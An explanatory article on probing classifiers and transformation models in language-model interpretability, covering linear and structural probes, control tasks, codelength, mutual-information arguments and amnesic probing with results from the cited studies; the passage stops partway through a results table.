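# Probing Representations and Modelling Transformations Between Them in Language Models

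## What are probes, and what would it mean to model a transformation?

A language model such as GPT or Llama is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make this prediction, the network turns each word into a long list of numbers and recalculates that list many times. Researchers call these lists representations and study them to find out what a model has learned and how it arrives at its answers.

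Probing is the most common way to find out what a representation contains. A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from its representation, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or whether a sentence contains a negation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, tentatively traces the practice to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors. Another line of work models the operation that turns one representation into another, for example the vector for a sentence into the vector for its negation, or the vector for a musician into the vector for an instrument. That idea goes back at least to 2001, when Paccanaro and Hinton proposed using one matrix for each relation.

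### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and one can picture it as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that comes up again below, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the space has 4,096 dimensions.

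The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at "bank" can reflect a "river" three words back. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each drawing on positions in its own pattern. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Each part adds its output to the existing vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the vector at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far, leaving aside some rescaling. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this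 running sum the residual stream, now the usual term. After the last layer, the network decodes the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer cancels it. They also note that layers can keep their contributions apart by using different subspaces, which are sets of directions within the larger space. They add that the individual coordinates aren't special, because if you rotated the whole space and rotated the matrices that act on it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there's no reason to expect tense to be stored in number 2,317 of the 4,096, and people look for it along directions instead.

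Two kinds of function come up often. A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, which can stretch, rotate, flip or flatten the space but keeps the origin fixed. An affine map multiplies by a matrix W and then adds a fixed vector b, so that h becomes Wh + b. Just adding a fixed vector is also an affine map, where W is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged.

Observing representations yields only correlations. To find out whether the network uses the information in a representation, researchers intervene: they change the representation inside the running model and watch the output. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One is to remove the part of h along a direction w by subtracting (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. Another is patching, in which researchers run the model on a different input, copy a representation from that run (or only its part in some subspace), and paste it into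 the current run. A third is to add a multiple of a chosen vector and see which way the output shifts. When interventions show that a set of components carries out a computation together, researchers call that set a circuit.

### A label out, or a vector out

Belinkov's definition of a probe involves two models that are easy to confuse. The original model f produces a representation of the input x at layer l, and the probe g maps that representation to a property z. In Belinkov's example, f classifies the sentiment of a text, while g predicts parts of speech, a task f was not trained on. Researchers first train f and freeze it, then run it over labelled examples and train g on the resulting vectors. If g predicts the labels correctly on held-out examples, z is decodable from layer l. The score can't show whether f uses z, because f's own task plays no part in training or testing g.

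The usual probe is linear. It computes Wh + b and converts the result into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, its answer depends only on whether the component of h along one direction exceeds a threshold.

A transformation model takes the same h as input and returns another representation, h′. Fitting one requires matched pairs of h and h′. The result is an operator, such as one matrix for one relation, which researchers hope also works on vectors not used to fit it.

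Operators commonly take the form Wh + b, the same formula as a linear probe, but an operator has to get more numbers right. A probe for negation produces one number, while an operator on Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has to produce 4,096. The distinction is less clear when a researcher decodes h′ into a word and scores only the word. The word is a label, so the operator and decoder together map a representation to a label, which makes them a probe.

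### Four things called a transformation

The literature uses "transformation" for at least four different things, and a result about one of them doesn't automatically say anything about the others.

One kind of transformation is an edit of the input, where we change a sentence and run the model on both versions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 648 such pairs, built from 162 questions and four templates. One prompt reads "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and its partner is the same without the "not". *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) treats edits like this as operations on the vectors of whole sentences. The original sentence's vector h and the edited sentence's vector h′ come from separate runs, so the model never turns h into h′. When it processes "not an amphibian", it has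 to work out the negation from the tokens, without the finished vector of the plain sentence to start from. Zhou and colleagues find that attention carries the vector for "not" to the position of the negated word. An operator that maps h to h′ therefore describes where negated sentences lie relative to plain ones, and it could do so very accurately without matching any step that the model carries out.

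**A relation between a subject and an object.** In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) study facts such as Miles Davis playing the trumpet. Their h is the vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and their h′ is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". They fit one affine map per relation, so the same W and b should take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba. Both vectors come from the same run, and the network gets from h to h′ over several layers, using the rest of the prompt, so the operator is a candidate description of a computation that the network actually performs. They say earlier work had located relational information in the network without describing the computation that the model performs on it. Their first check, faithfulness, measures how often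 the word decoded from the operator's output matches the model's own prediction.

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) studies how representations change from one layer to the next, rather than what they encode. The layer itself is this transformation, and its weights give the exact formula, but we lack a simpler description. Yoo writes the next layer's representation as T(h) + r(h), where h is the current representation, T handles each token separately, and r is whatever T fails to reproduce. To see how much r matters, one can replace the layer's actual output with T(h), run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's predictions change.

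**An event in the situation that a text describes.** *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle with seven boxes. The apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. Three instructions then put a watch into Box 1, take a jar out of Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The model has to say what Box 1 now contains, which is the peach, the watch and the apple. To model a move as a transformation, we would look for an operator that maps a vector for the boxes before the move to a vector for the boxes after it. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that either vector exists. A model could answer correctly by going back over the text at the end, without having kept a running record of the boxes.

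### Two operations with the same probe score

A made-up example shows what a transformation model can add. Suppose each representation is a vector of two numbers. Plain sentences are at (x, 1), where x is −3, −1, 1 or 3 and stands for what the sentence is about. Negated sentences have −1 as their second number. Two operations could describe what negation does. Operation A subtracts (0, 2) from the vector, and operation B multiplies the vector by −1.

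| Plain sentence | After A | After B | After A twice | After B twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | (−3, −3) | (−3, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −3) | (1, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, −1) | (3, −3) | (3, 1) |

A and B yield the same four points, in opposite order. A polarity probe trains on a set of plain points and a set of negated points, and both sets are the same under either operation. The probe learns to check whether the height is above zero, and it scores 100% either way. A more powerful probe couldn't distinguish A from B either, because the two datasets are identical. Yet A and B describe negation very differently. A keeps x, so the sentence stays about the same thing, while B reverses x.

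We can tell A from B if we know the pairs, but not from the average move alone. Under A, every point moves by (0, −2). Under B, the four moves are (6, −2), (2, −2), (−2, −2) and (−6, −2), which also average to (0, −2). The mean difference vector, which is the average of "after" minus "before" over many pairs, is therefore the same for both. If B is the true transformation, adding this vector to every "before" point gives the right set of "after" points but matches every sentence with the wrong partner.

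The operations also differ when applied twice. B returns every point to its start, which is roughly what a double negation should do. A moves points further down, to height −3, where there are no sentences. This is a simple composition test, which checks whether applying two operators in turn gives the same representation that the model itself produces after both changes.

Composition tests can reveal differences that even a full set of pairs misses. For example, an operation that flips the height and leaves x alone, sending (x, y) to (x, −y), agrees with A on every plain sentence, and the two differ only when applied a second time. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013) proposed something close to this flip in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*. They split a word's vector into a domain (colour, in the case of "blue") and a value (which colour). Negation keeps the domain and multiplies part of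 the value by −μ, where μ is between 0 and 1, so a double negation restores only μ² of that part. They intended this shrinkage because "good" is more positive than "not bad", and they expect "not not bad" to fall somewhere in the middle.

Probes can still tell A from B. Suppose we train a different probe, one for the sign of x, on the plain sentences only, and test it on the negated points, giving each the label of its plain partner. It scores 100% under A and 0% under B. This works because copying labels from partner to partner puts back into the data the pairing that the polarity probe discarded.

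In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) ran a version of this test with truth in place of x. They trained linear probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it ranks every such pair backwards. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored almost perfectly on plain statements but close to 0 on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated statements.

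Poulis and colleagues label each statement by its own truth, which flips when "not" is added. An operation like A, which leaves the probed coordinate unchanged, should therefore give a score near 0, while one like B should give good transfer. On this single coordinate, the model seems to shift from resembling A in earlier layers to resembling B in later ones. It is unclear how general this is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies the same design to six topics, on the hypothesis that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe.

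Still, a transfer test checks only one property at a time. Suppose an operation lowers the height by 2 but also swaps x = 1 with x = 3, and −1 with −3. The sign of x stays the same, so the sign probe scores 100%, as it does under A, even though every sentence is matched with the wrong partner. A probe for the exact value of x would detect this, but with 4,096 dimensions there will usually be some coordinate that no probe tests. An operator has to predict every coordinate, but its average error can be small even when its errors are large in the few directions that matter for negation.

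## What have probes found in language models?

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each for a different property of a sentence. The tense task shows how a probing study works and how easy it is to misread the score.

### Probing for tense

The sentences came from a corpus of books and were 5 to 28 words long. An automatic parser labelled each main verb as past or present. The training set has 100,000 sentences, and the sets for choosing settings and for the final test have 10,000 each, with both tenses equally common. No main-verb form appears in more than one of the three sets, so a probe can't do well just by memorising that "walked" is past.

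Next they ran every sentence through a frozen encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector. Their encoders were recurrent and convolutional networks, which transformers have since largely replaced. With a transformer, researchers also have to choose which token's vector to probe (or average several), and usually repeat the procedure at each layer. Their main probe, which they trained on the sentence vectors, was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, in case the encoders stored some properties in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

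A probe for the tense of the main verb got 89.5% of the test sentences right when it used an encoder trained to translate English into French. Guessing gives 50%, but averaging the ready-made word vectors that the encoder takes as input gives 89.1%, and the same encoder with random, untrained weights gives 89.2%. Learning to translate therefore added 0.3 points. Conneau and colleagues explain that a rough average of the words is enough because English is redundant here. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence.

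Other properties give training more room to matter:

| Property (accuracy in %) | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
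| Two neighbouring words swapped or not | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| One word replaced by an odd one or not | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

The ten-point gain on top-level phrases is much better evidence that the encoder learned something about syntax than the higher score on tense. Training did not improve the score on the odd-word task. One of the researchers checked 200 of the parser's tense labels by hand and found 85% correct, so a score near 90% partly measures agreement with the parser's mistakes.

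### The directions a linear probe reads

A linear probe can pick up less than a neural network probe can, but its weights show which directions it uses. For a property with several possible values, the weight matrix W has one row wᵢ for each value i, and the probe predicts the value with the highest score, wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Moving h at right angles to all the rows changes no score, so the prediction depends only on the projection of h onto the subspace the rows span.

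In practice this subspace is small. The base version of BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in hidden words, uses vectors of 768 numbers, while a probe with 20 classes reads a subspace of at most 20 dimensions. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) examines where words lie inside such a subspace. The model may also hold the property outside the subspace, because if two directions carry the same information, the probe can learn to use either one or a blend of both.

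### From layer to layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear probe on every layer of several image classifiers to predict the same labels as the network. In ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers, the probes' error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every block in between. Training directly pushes only the last layer to produce vectors that a linear classifier can separate, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

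Alain and Bengio discuss an apparent paradox: a linear classifier can do better on later layers, even though a layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and so can't add information about the image. The classifier can do better because later layers arrange the information in a form that is easier for it to use. A language model's layers can't add information about the text either, if we take the vectors at all positions together. But the vector at a single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions.

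In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked where in BERT different kinds of linguistic information become available. They used eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). Their probes saw only the vectors of the words being labelled. To decide whether "she" refers to "the doctor", for example, a probe would get only the vectors for those two phrases, so any help from the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

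For each task, they trained one probe on layer 0 alone (the word vectors before any context), another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain Δ(ℓ) is how much the score rises when the probe can also use layer ℓ. They summarise the gains as an expected layer:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summing from layer 1 upwards

If the scores for layers 0, 1 and 2 were 60, 80 and 90, the gains would be 20 and 10, and the expected layer would be (1×20 + 2×10)/30, or about 1.3.

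"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" reported that in the 24-layer version of BERT, information about parts of speech appeared first, followed in later layers by constituents (phrases), dependencies (links between words), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. This is roughly the order in which older language-processing software ran its separate modules. Syntactic information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across most of the network.

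The order is only an average. On many tasks, most of the gain came in the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. In the data they used to follow single sentences, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. Single sentences can also break the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's lower layers label Toronto as a place. That label changes to an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic-role probe has identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked, although semantic roles come after entity types in the average order.

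### Reading a parse tree from distances

All of these probes predict one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's vectors contain a sentence's whole dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. We can rebuild the tree from these distances, since two words are linked if their distance is 1.

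Their structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, which should make squared distances between word vectors match distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words in the same sentence, and d is their distance in the tree. Training adjusts B to minimize the average absolute difference between the two sides. To recover a tree, one connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance, called a minimum spanning tree.

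*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's essay on the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "store" and "was" are next to each other, but the subject of "was" is "chef". In the tree, "chef" is 1 link from "was", while "store" is 3 links from "chef" and 4 from "was". Suppose B sends "chef" to (0, 0), "was" to (1, 0) and "store" to (0, √3). The squared distances are then 1, 3 and 1 + 3 = 4, as in the tree. The spanning tree for these three words links "chef" to both "was" and "store", but doesn't link "store" to "was".

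The example also shows why squaring helps. With ordinary distances of 1, 3 and 4, the three points would have to lie on a straight line, and if a word has three neighbours, no arrangement of points gives the right distances. Squared distances can match the tree because each link can have its own direction, at right angles to the others. Hewitt and Manning found that the squared version worked better in practice.

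They tested the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with trees checked by people, and counted the share of links it placed correctly, ignoring their direction. Layer 15 of BERT-large, which has 24 layers, reached 82.5%. Linking each word to the next scored 48.9%. The best baseline, at 59.8%, took word vectors without context and passed them through a recurrent layer with random weights. The same kind of probe did much worse on that baseline than on BERT, so it can't simply have learned to parse by itself. Giving B more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024, brought no improvement. A second matrix, trained so that the squared length of a word's vector gives its depth in the tree, found the root of the sentence about 90% of the time.

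*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines this probe with the expected layer to see which parts of the tree appear first. It separates the links inside small phrases, such as "a major stir", from the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. Using 50,000 single-clause sentences for training and testing, it found that the links to the main verb had the highest expected layer in both sizes of BERT. The probe can therefore read the structure of small phrases from earlier layers than the structure of the clause containing them.

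The same study tried to connect this order to behaviour. BERT-base preferred the grammatical version of a sentence like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" (rather than "avoids") in 984 of 1,000 cases. The study reports that success depends on the layer at which the clause structure appears, but BERT-base failed only 16 times, so I'd be wary of relying on that comparison. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), which trained three kinds of syntax probe, found that probing does not explain how well models perform on targeted syntax tests.

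### Where structural probes go wrong

In his essay, Hewitt shows four sentences in which the probe keeps subject and verb close together despite the nouns between them, and leaves a proper study to others. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues carried one out in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), using BERT-large and two small open models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used the structural probe and an extension of it, the polar probe, which was proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). Squared distance doesn't give the type of a link or which word depends on which, so the polar probe also uses the angle between word vectors.

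Both probes were trained on ordinary English sentences and tested on 80,000 artificial ones that varied a few features at a time. Both did worse when a subject and its verb were further apart. Putting three words between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Links deep in the tree were also harder. At depth 10, the probe did about as well as plain distances between the model's vectors, without B. The predictability of the words made little difference, which suggests that the probes weren't just picking up common word combinations.

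In sentences of the form "The mouse by the cat moves", where a short phrase separates the subject from the verb, the polar probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones, often linking the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse". It did worse when both nouns agreed with the verb in number. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, possibly because its attention runs in both directions, whereas in the other two models the vector for "mouse" can't reflect anything that comes after it.

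It's hard to say whether the probes or the models are at fault. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which would train a probe to favour such links. They also consider that the models may store syntax in a form that a linear map distorts, or may not fully represent it. Still, both probes recovered syntax far better than the untransformed vectors or a baseline that uses only word order. So the 2019 finding extends to left-to-right models, but an average score over ordinary text makes the probes look more reliable than they are, because most links in such text are short.

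### Following a subspace through training

A linear probe picks out a subspace, so researchers can compare two probes by their subspaces as well as their scores. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) did this for BERT during training. They used snapshots from across 2 million training steps, taken from copies of BERT that started from five different sets of random weights, and trained further copies to add snapshots from the early stages. They probed each of the resulting 290 snapshots for nine tasks.

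Probe scores rose most steeply between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for parts of speech had reached 90% of their final value by step 10,000, or 0.5% of the way through training. Scores for links between words levelled off at about step 100,000, and scores for names of people and organisations kept improving after that. Probes on the untrained snapshots scored above 60% on parts of speech, probably because a probe can memorise the fixed random vector that each word starts with.

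To allow for this, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to send the probe and the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. A probe that has to memorise a lot takes many bits to send. By this measure, BERT's information about parts of speech kept getting easier to extract even after the score had stopped rising.

They then measured the angles between the subspaces of successive snapshots, where 0° means the same subspace and 90° means no direction in common. The angle was around 45° during the steep phase and still between 5° and 20° by the end of training. So the subspace can move a good deal while the score stays flat, and a direction found in one snapshot may be out of date in a later one.

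The angles between copies that started from different random weights were above 80°, although the information was at similar depths. Individual coordinates aren't special, so two networks can hold the same information in rotated versions of the same arrangement. The order of layers that Tenney and colleagues found took a long time to appear. The tasks drew on similar layers for much of training and had separated only by about step 500,000, with topic in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and sentiment in the higher layers.

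Probing can follow change over time in this way by comparing snapshots. The angles measure how far a subspace has moved, but they don't provide a function that maps the earlier vectors to the later ones.

### Spatial relations in Llama 3.2

Researchers have also used linear probes to look for information other than grammar, such as spatial relations. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama 3.2 model on descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". The descriptions were built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, and non-linear ones did no better. But the prompts name the relation, so a probe could succeed even if the model's vector recorded only the word "above".

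If the model had something like a map, the vector for "above" plus the vector for "right" should point the same way as the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". At layer 24, the average cosine similarity between such sums and the vectors for the diagonals was only 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It rose to 0.99 after Tehenan and colleagues projected the vectors onto the few directions along which they varied most. So the relations add up almost exactly within a small subspace, but most of what is in these vectors lies outside it and doesn't add up in the same way.

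They also added one of these directions to the model's vector just before it answered a question about where an object was. The answer changed to the intended relation every time for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% of cases for "right", in 62% for "in front" and in only 5% for "behind". This shows that the directions can affect the output. It's weaker evidence for a map, because a direction that only makes the word "above" more likely would have the same effect.

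### How simple a reader is enough?

A probing study shows that a particular kind of probe can recover a property from a particular layer better than some baseline can. A low score can mean that the probe was too simple, rather than that the information was missing. Conneau and colleagues tested an encoder that had learned to reproduce its input sentence from the vector alone, so the vector had to contain the words in some form. Yet when their probe had to pick out which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, it was right only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the untrained version of the same encoder. Conneau and colleagues suggest that training had stored the words in a more complicated way.

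If a linear probe can read a property from a vector, the next layer could extract that property in its first step, because attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the vector by a matrix. This is why people care that parts of speech or spatial relations are linearly decodable, and not just decodable by some large network. However, the next layer may not have learned the matrix needed to extract them.

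## What does a high probe score leave unsettled?

Even a linear probe has enough weights to memorise many of its training examples. A probe that sorts vectors of 4,096 numbers into 45 parts of speech has more than 180,000 weights. Suppose the vector at "dog" identifies the word. The probe can then learn from training examples that "dog" is a noun and label "dog" correctly in new sentences, even if the language model represents nothing about grammar. Conneau and colleagues guarded against this by keeping any verb form from appearing in both training and test sentences. But words like "the" appear almost everywhere, so researchers need another check for many tasks.

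### Random tags as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. They call this a control task. Nothing about English connects "dog" with "adverb", so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They trained the same type of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and took the difference:

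selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These results are for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its small advantage on real tags may come from memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced accuracy and made memorising harder. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably help. In another task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. The control version gave each word in the vocabulary one fixed answer, which was either the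 word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The large network did slightly better on this arbitrary task (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher on accuracy only because probes can identify words more easily there.

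High selectivity is not enough to conclude that a representation genuinely encodes a property, though Barez and colleagues write that it indicates this. A probe that labels words as adverbs because they end in "-ly" would be highly selective, since endings don't help predict random tags, but it would be relying on spelling rather than grammar.

A control task has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a vector from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average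 of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Some researchers object to the idea of control tasks. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising when learning a language involves memorising so many words. They add that random tags are unlike real ones, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that trains a prompt to make the language model itself produce the label. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests there had suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe. After all, the random tag depends only on the word, which the vector usually identifies.

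### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with codelength, the measure that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used to follow BERT through training. Suppose Alice has the vectors and the correct tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits if p is 0.99. With no probe and 45 equally likely tags, each tag takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

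Bob doesn't have the probe yet, though, so its cost has to count too. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights whose exact value matters less:

codelength = bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(correct tag | vector)

In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags at 5.5 bits each, and she and Bob each train an identical probe on them. She uses her probe to encode the next batch, both retrain on all the tags sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has every tag. Alice never sends the probe's weights, and the total number of bits is small if the probe learns from few examples.

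Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tags and a probe with two hidden layers. The codelengths are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

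On layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to send. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the real tags still take fewer bits. The online code gave similar results. Codelength hardly changed across ten probe settings, so researchers don't have to search for a probe of the right size.

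Selectivity and codelength can disagree. Layer 2 scores higher than layer 1 on selectivity (7.9 against 5.6 in this table), but the real tags take fewer bits on layer 1. Selectivity rises when words become harder to identify, even if their parts of speech become no easier to read. Codelength more directly measures how accessible parts of speech are. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead judges probes on accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either one alone.

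### Information that was already in the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the aim is to measure information, looking for simple probes is a mistake. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R, which is how much R reduces our uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation R. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits. Their probe needed 0.23 bits per word to specify the label from multilingual BERT's vectors. No probe can need fewer than H(T | R) bits on average, so the vectors hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the label. A better probe can only raise this lower bound towards the true value. They conclude that one should use the best probe available, however complex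 it is.

Their next argument casts doubt on probing itself. As Alain and Bengio noted about layers, processing can't add information, so BERT's vectors contain at most as much information about the label as the sentence does. But two different sentences almost never produce the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors must therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure how well sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about the language. It would give the same result for an untrained network, as long as that network produced different vectors for different sentences.

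They also compared BERT with fastText, ready-made word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five. In English, it needed 0.23 bits, compared with 0.39 for fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). On the type of link between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

For Turkish, Pimentel and colleagues measured 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech in BERT than in fastText. By their own argument, BERT can't actually contain less, because a BERT vector in principle reveals the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a limited number of examples. So even their strong probes, each the best of 50 trained models, partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

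Ease of extraction is also the best reply to their argument. An encrypted letter holds the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. A network's next layer is similarly limited because it can perform only a few operations. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that future work study ease of extraction, although they don't define it. They warn that counting a probe's layers isn't enough, since a network with a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is wide enough. Codelength is a more careful definition, but it measures how hard extraction is for a probe that researchers train from scratch. What is easy for that probe may not be easy for the language model's own later layers, which may not use the information at all.

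### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. They then froze the networks and probed the sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both tenses. The probe scored 82.79% on one recurrent network, and 82.93% on the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

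Much of this came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the same type of network started from random word vectors instead and was trained on the full dataset, its tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above the 50% expected from guessing, and it again made little difference whether tense could help with the task. The past-tense filter's labels agreed with the original probing labels only 89% of the time, a problem that an artificial task avoids. Networks had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes could tell which strings contained a "c" well above chance, though less well when the network's vectors were smaller. It seems that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't need for its task.

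One way to test whether a trained model uses a property is to remove the property and see how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the base version of BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it read from every vector. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

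| Property | Guessing (%) | Probe (%) | Directions removed | Words right before (%) | Words right after (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
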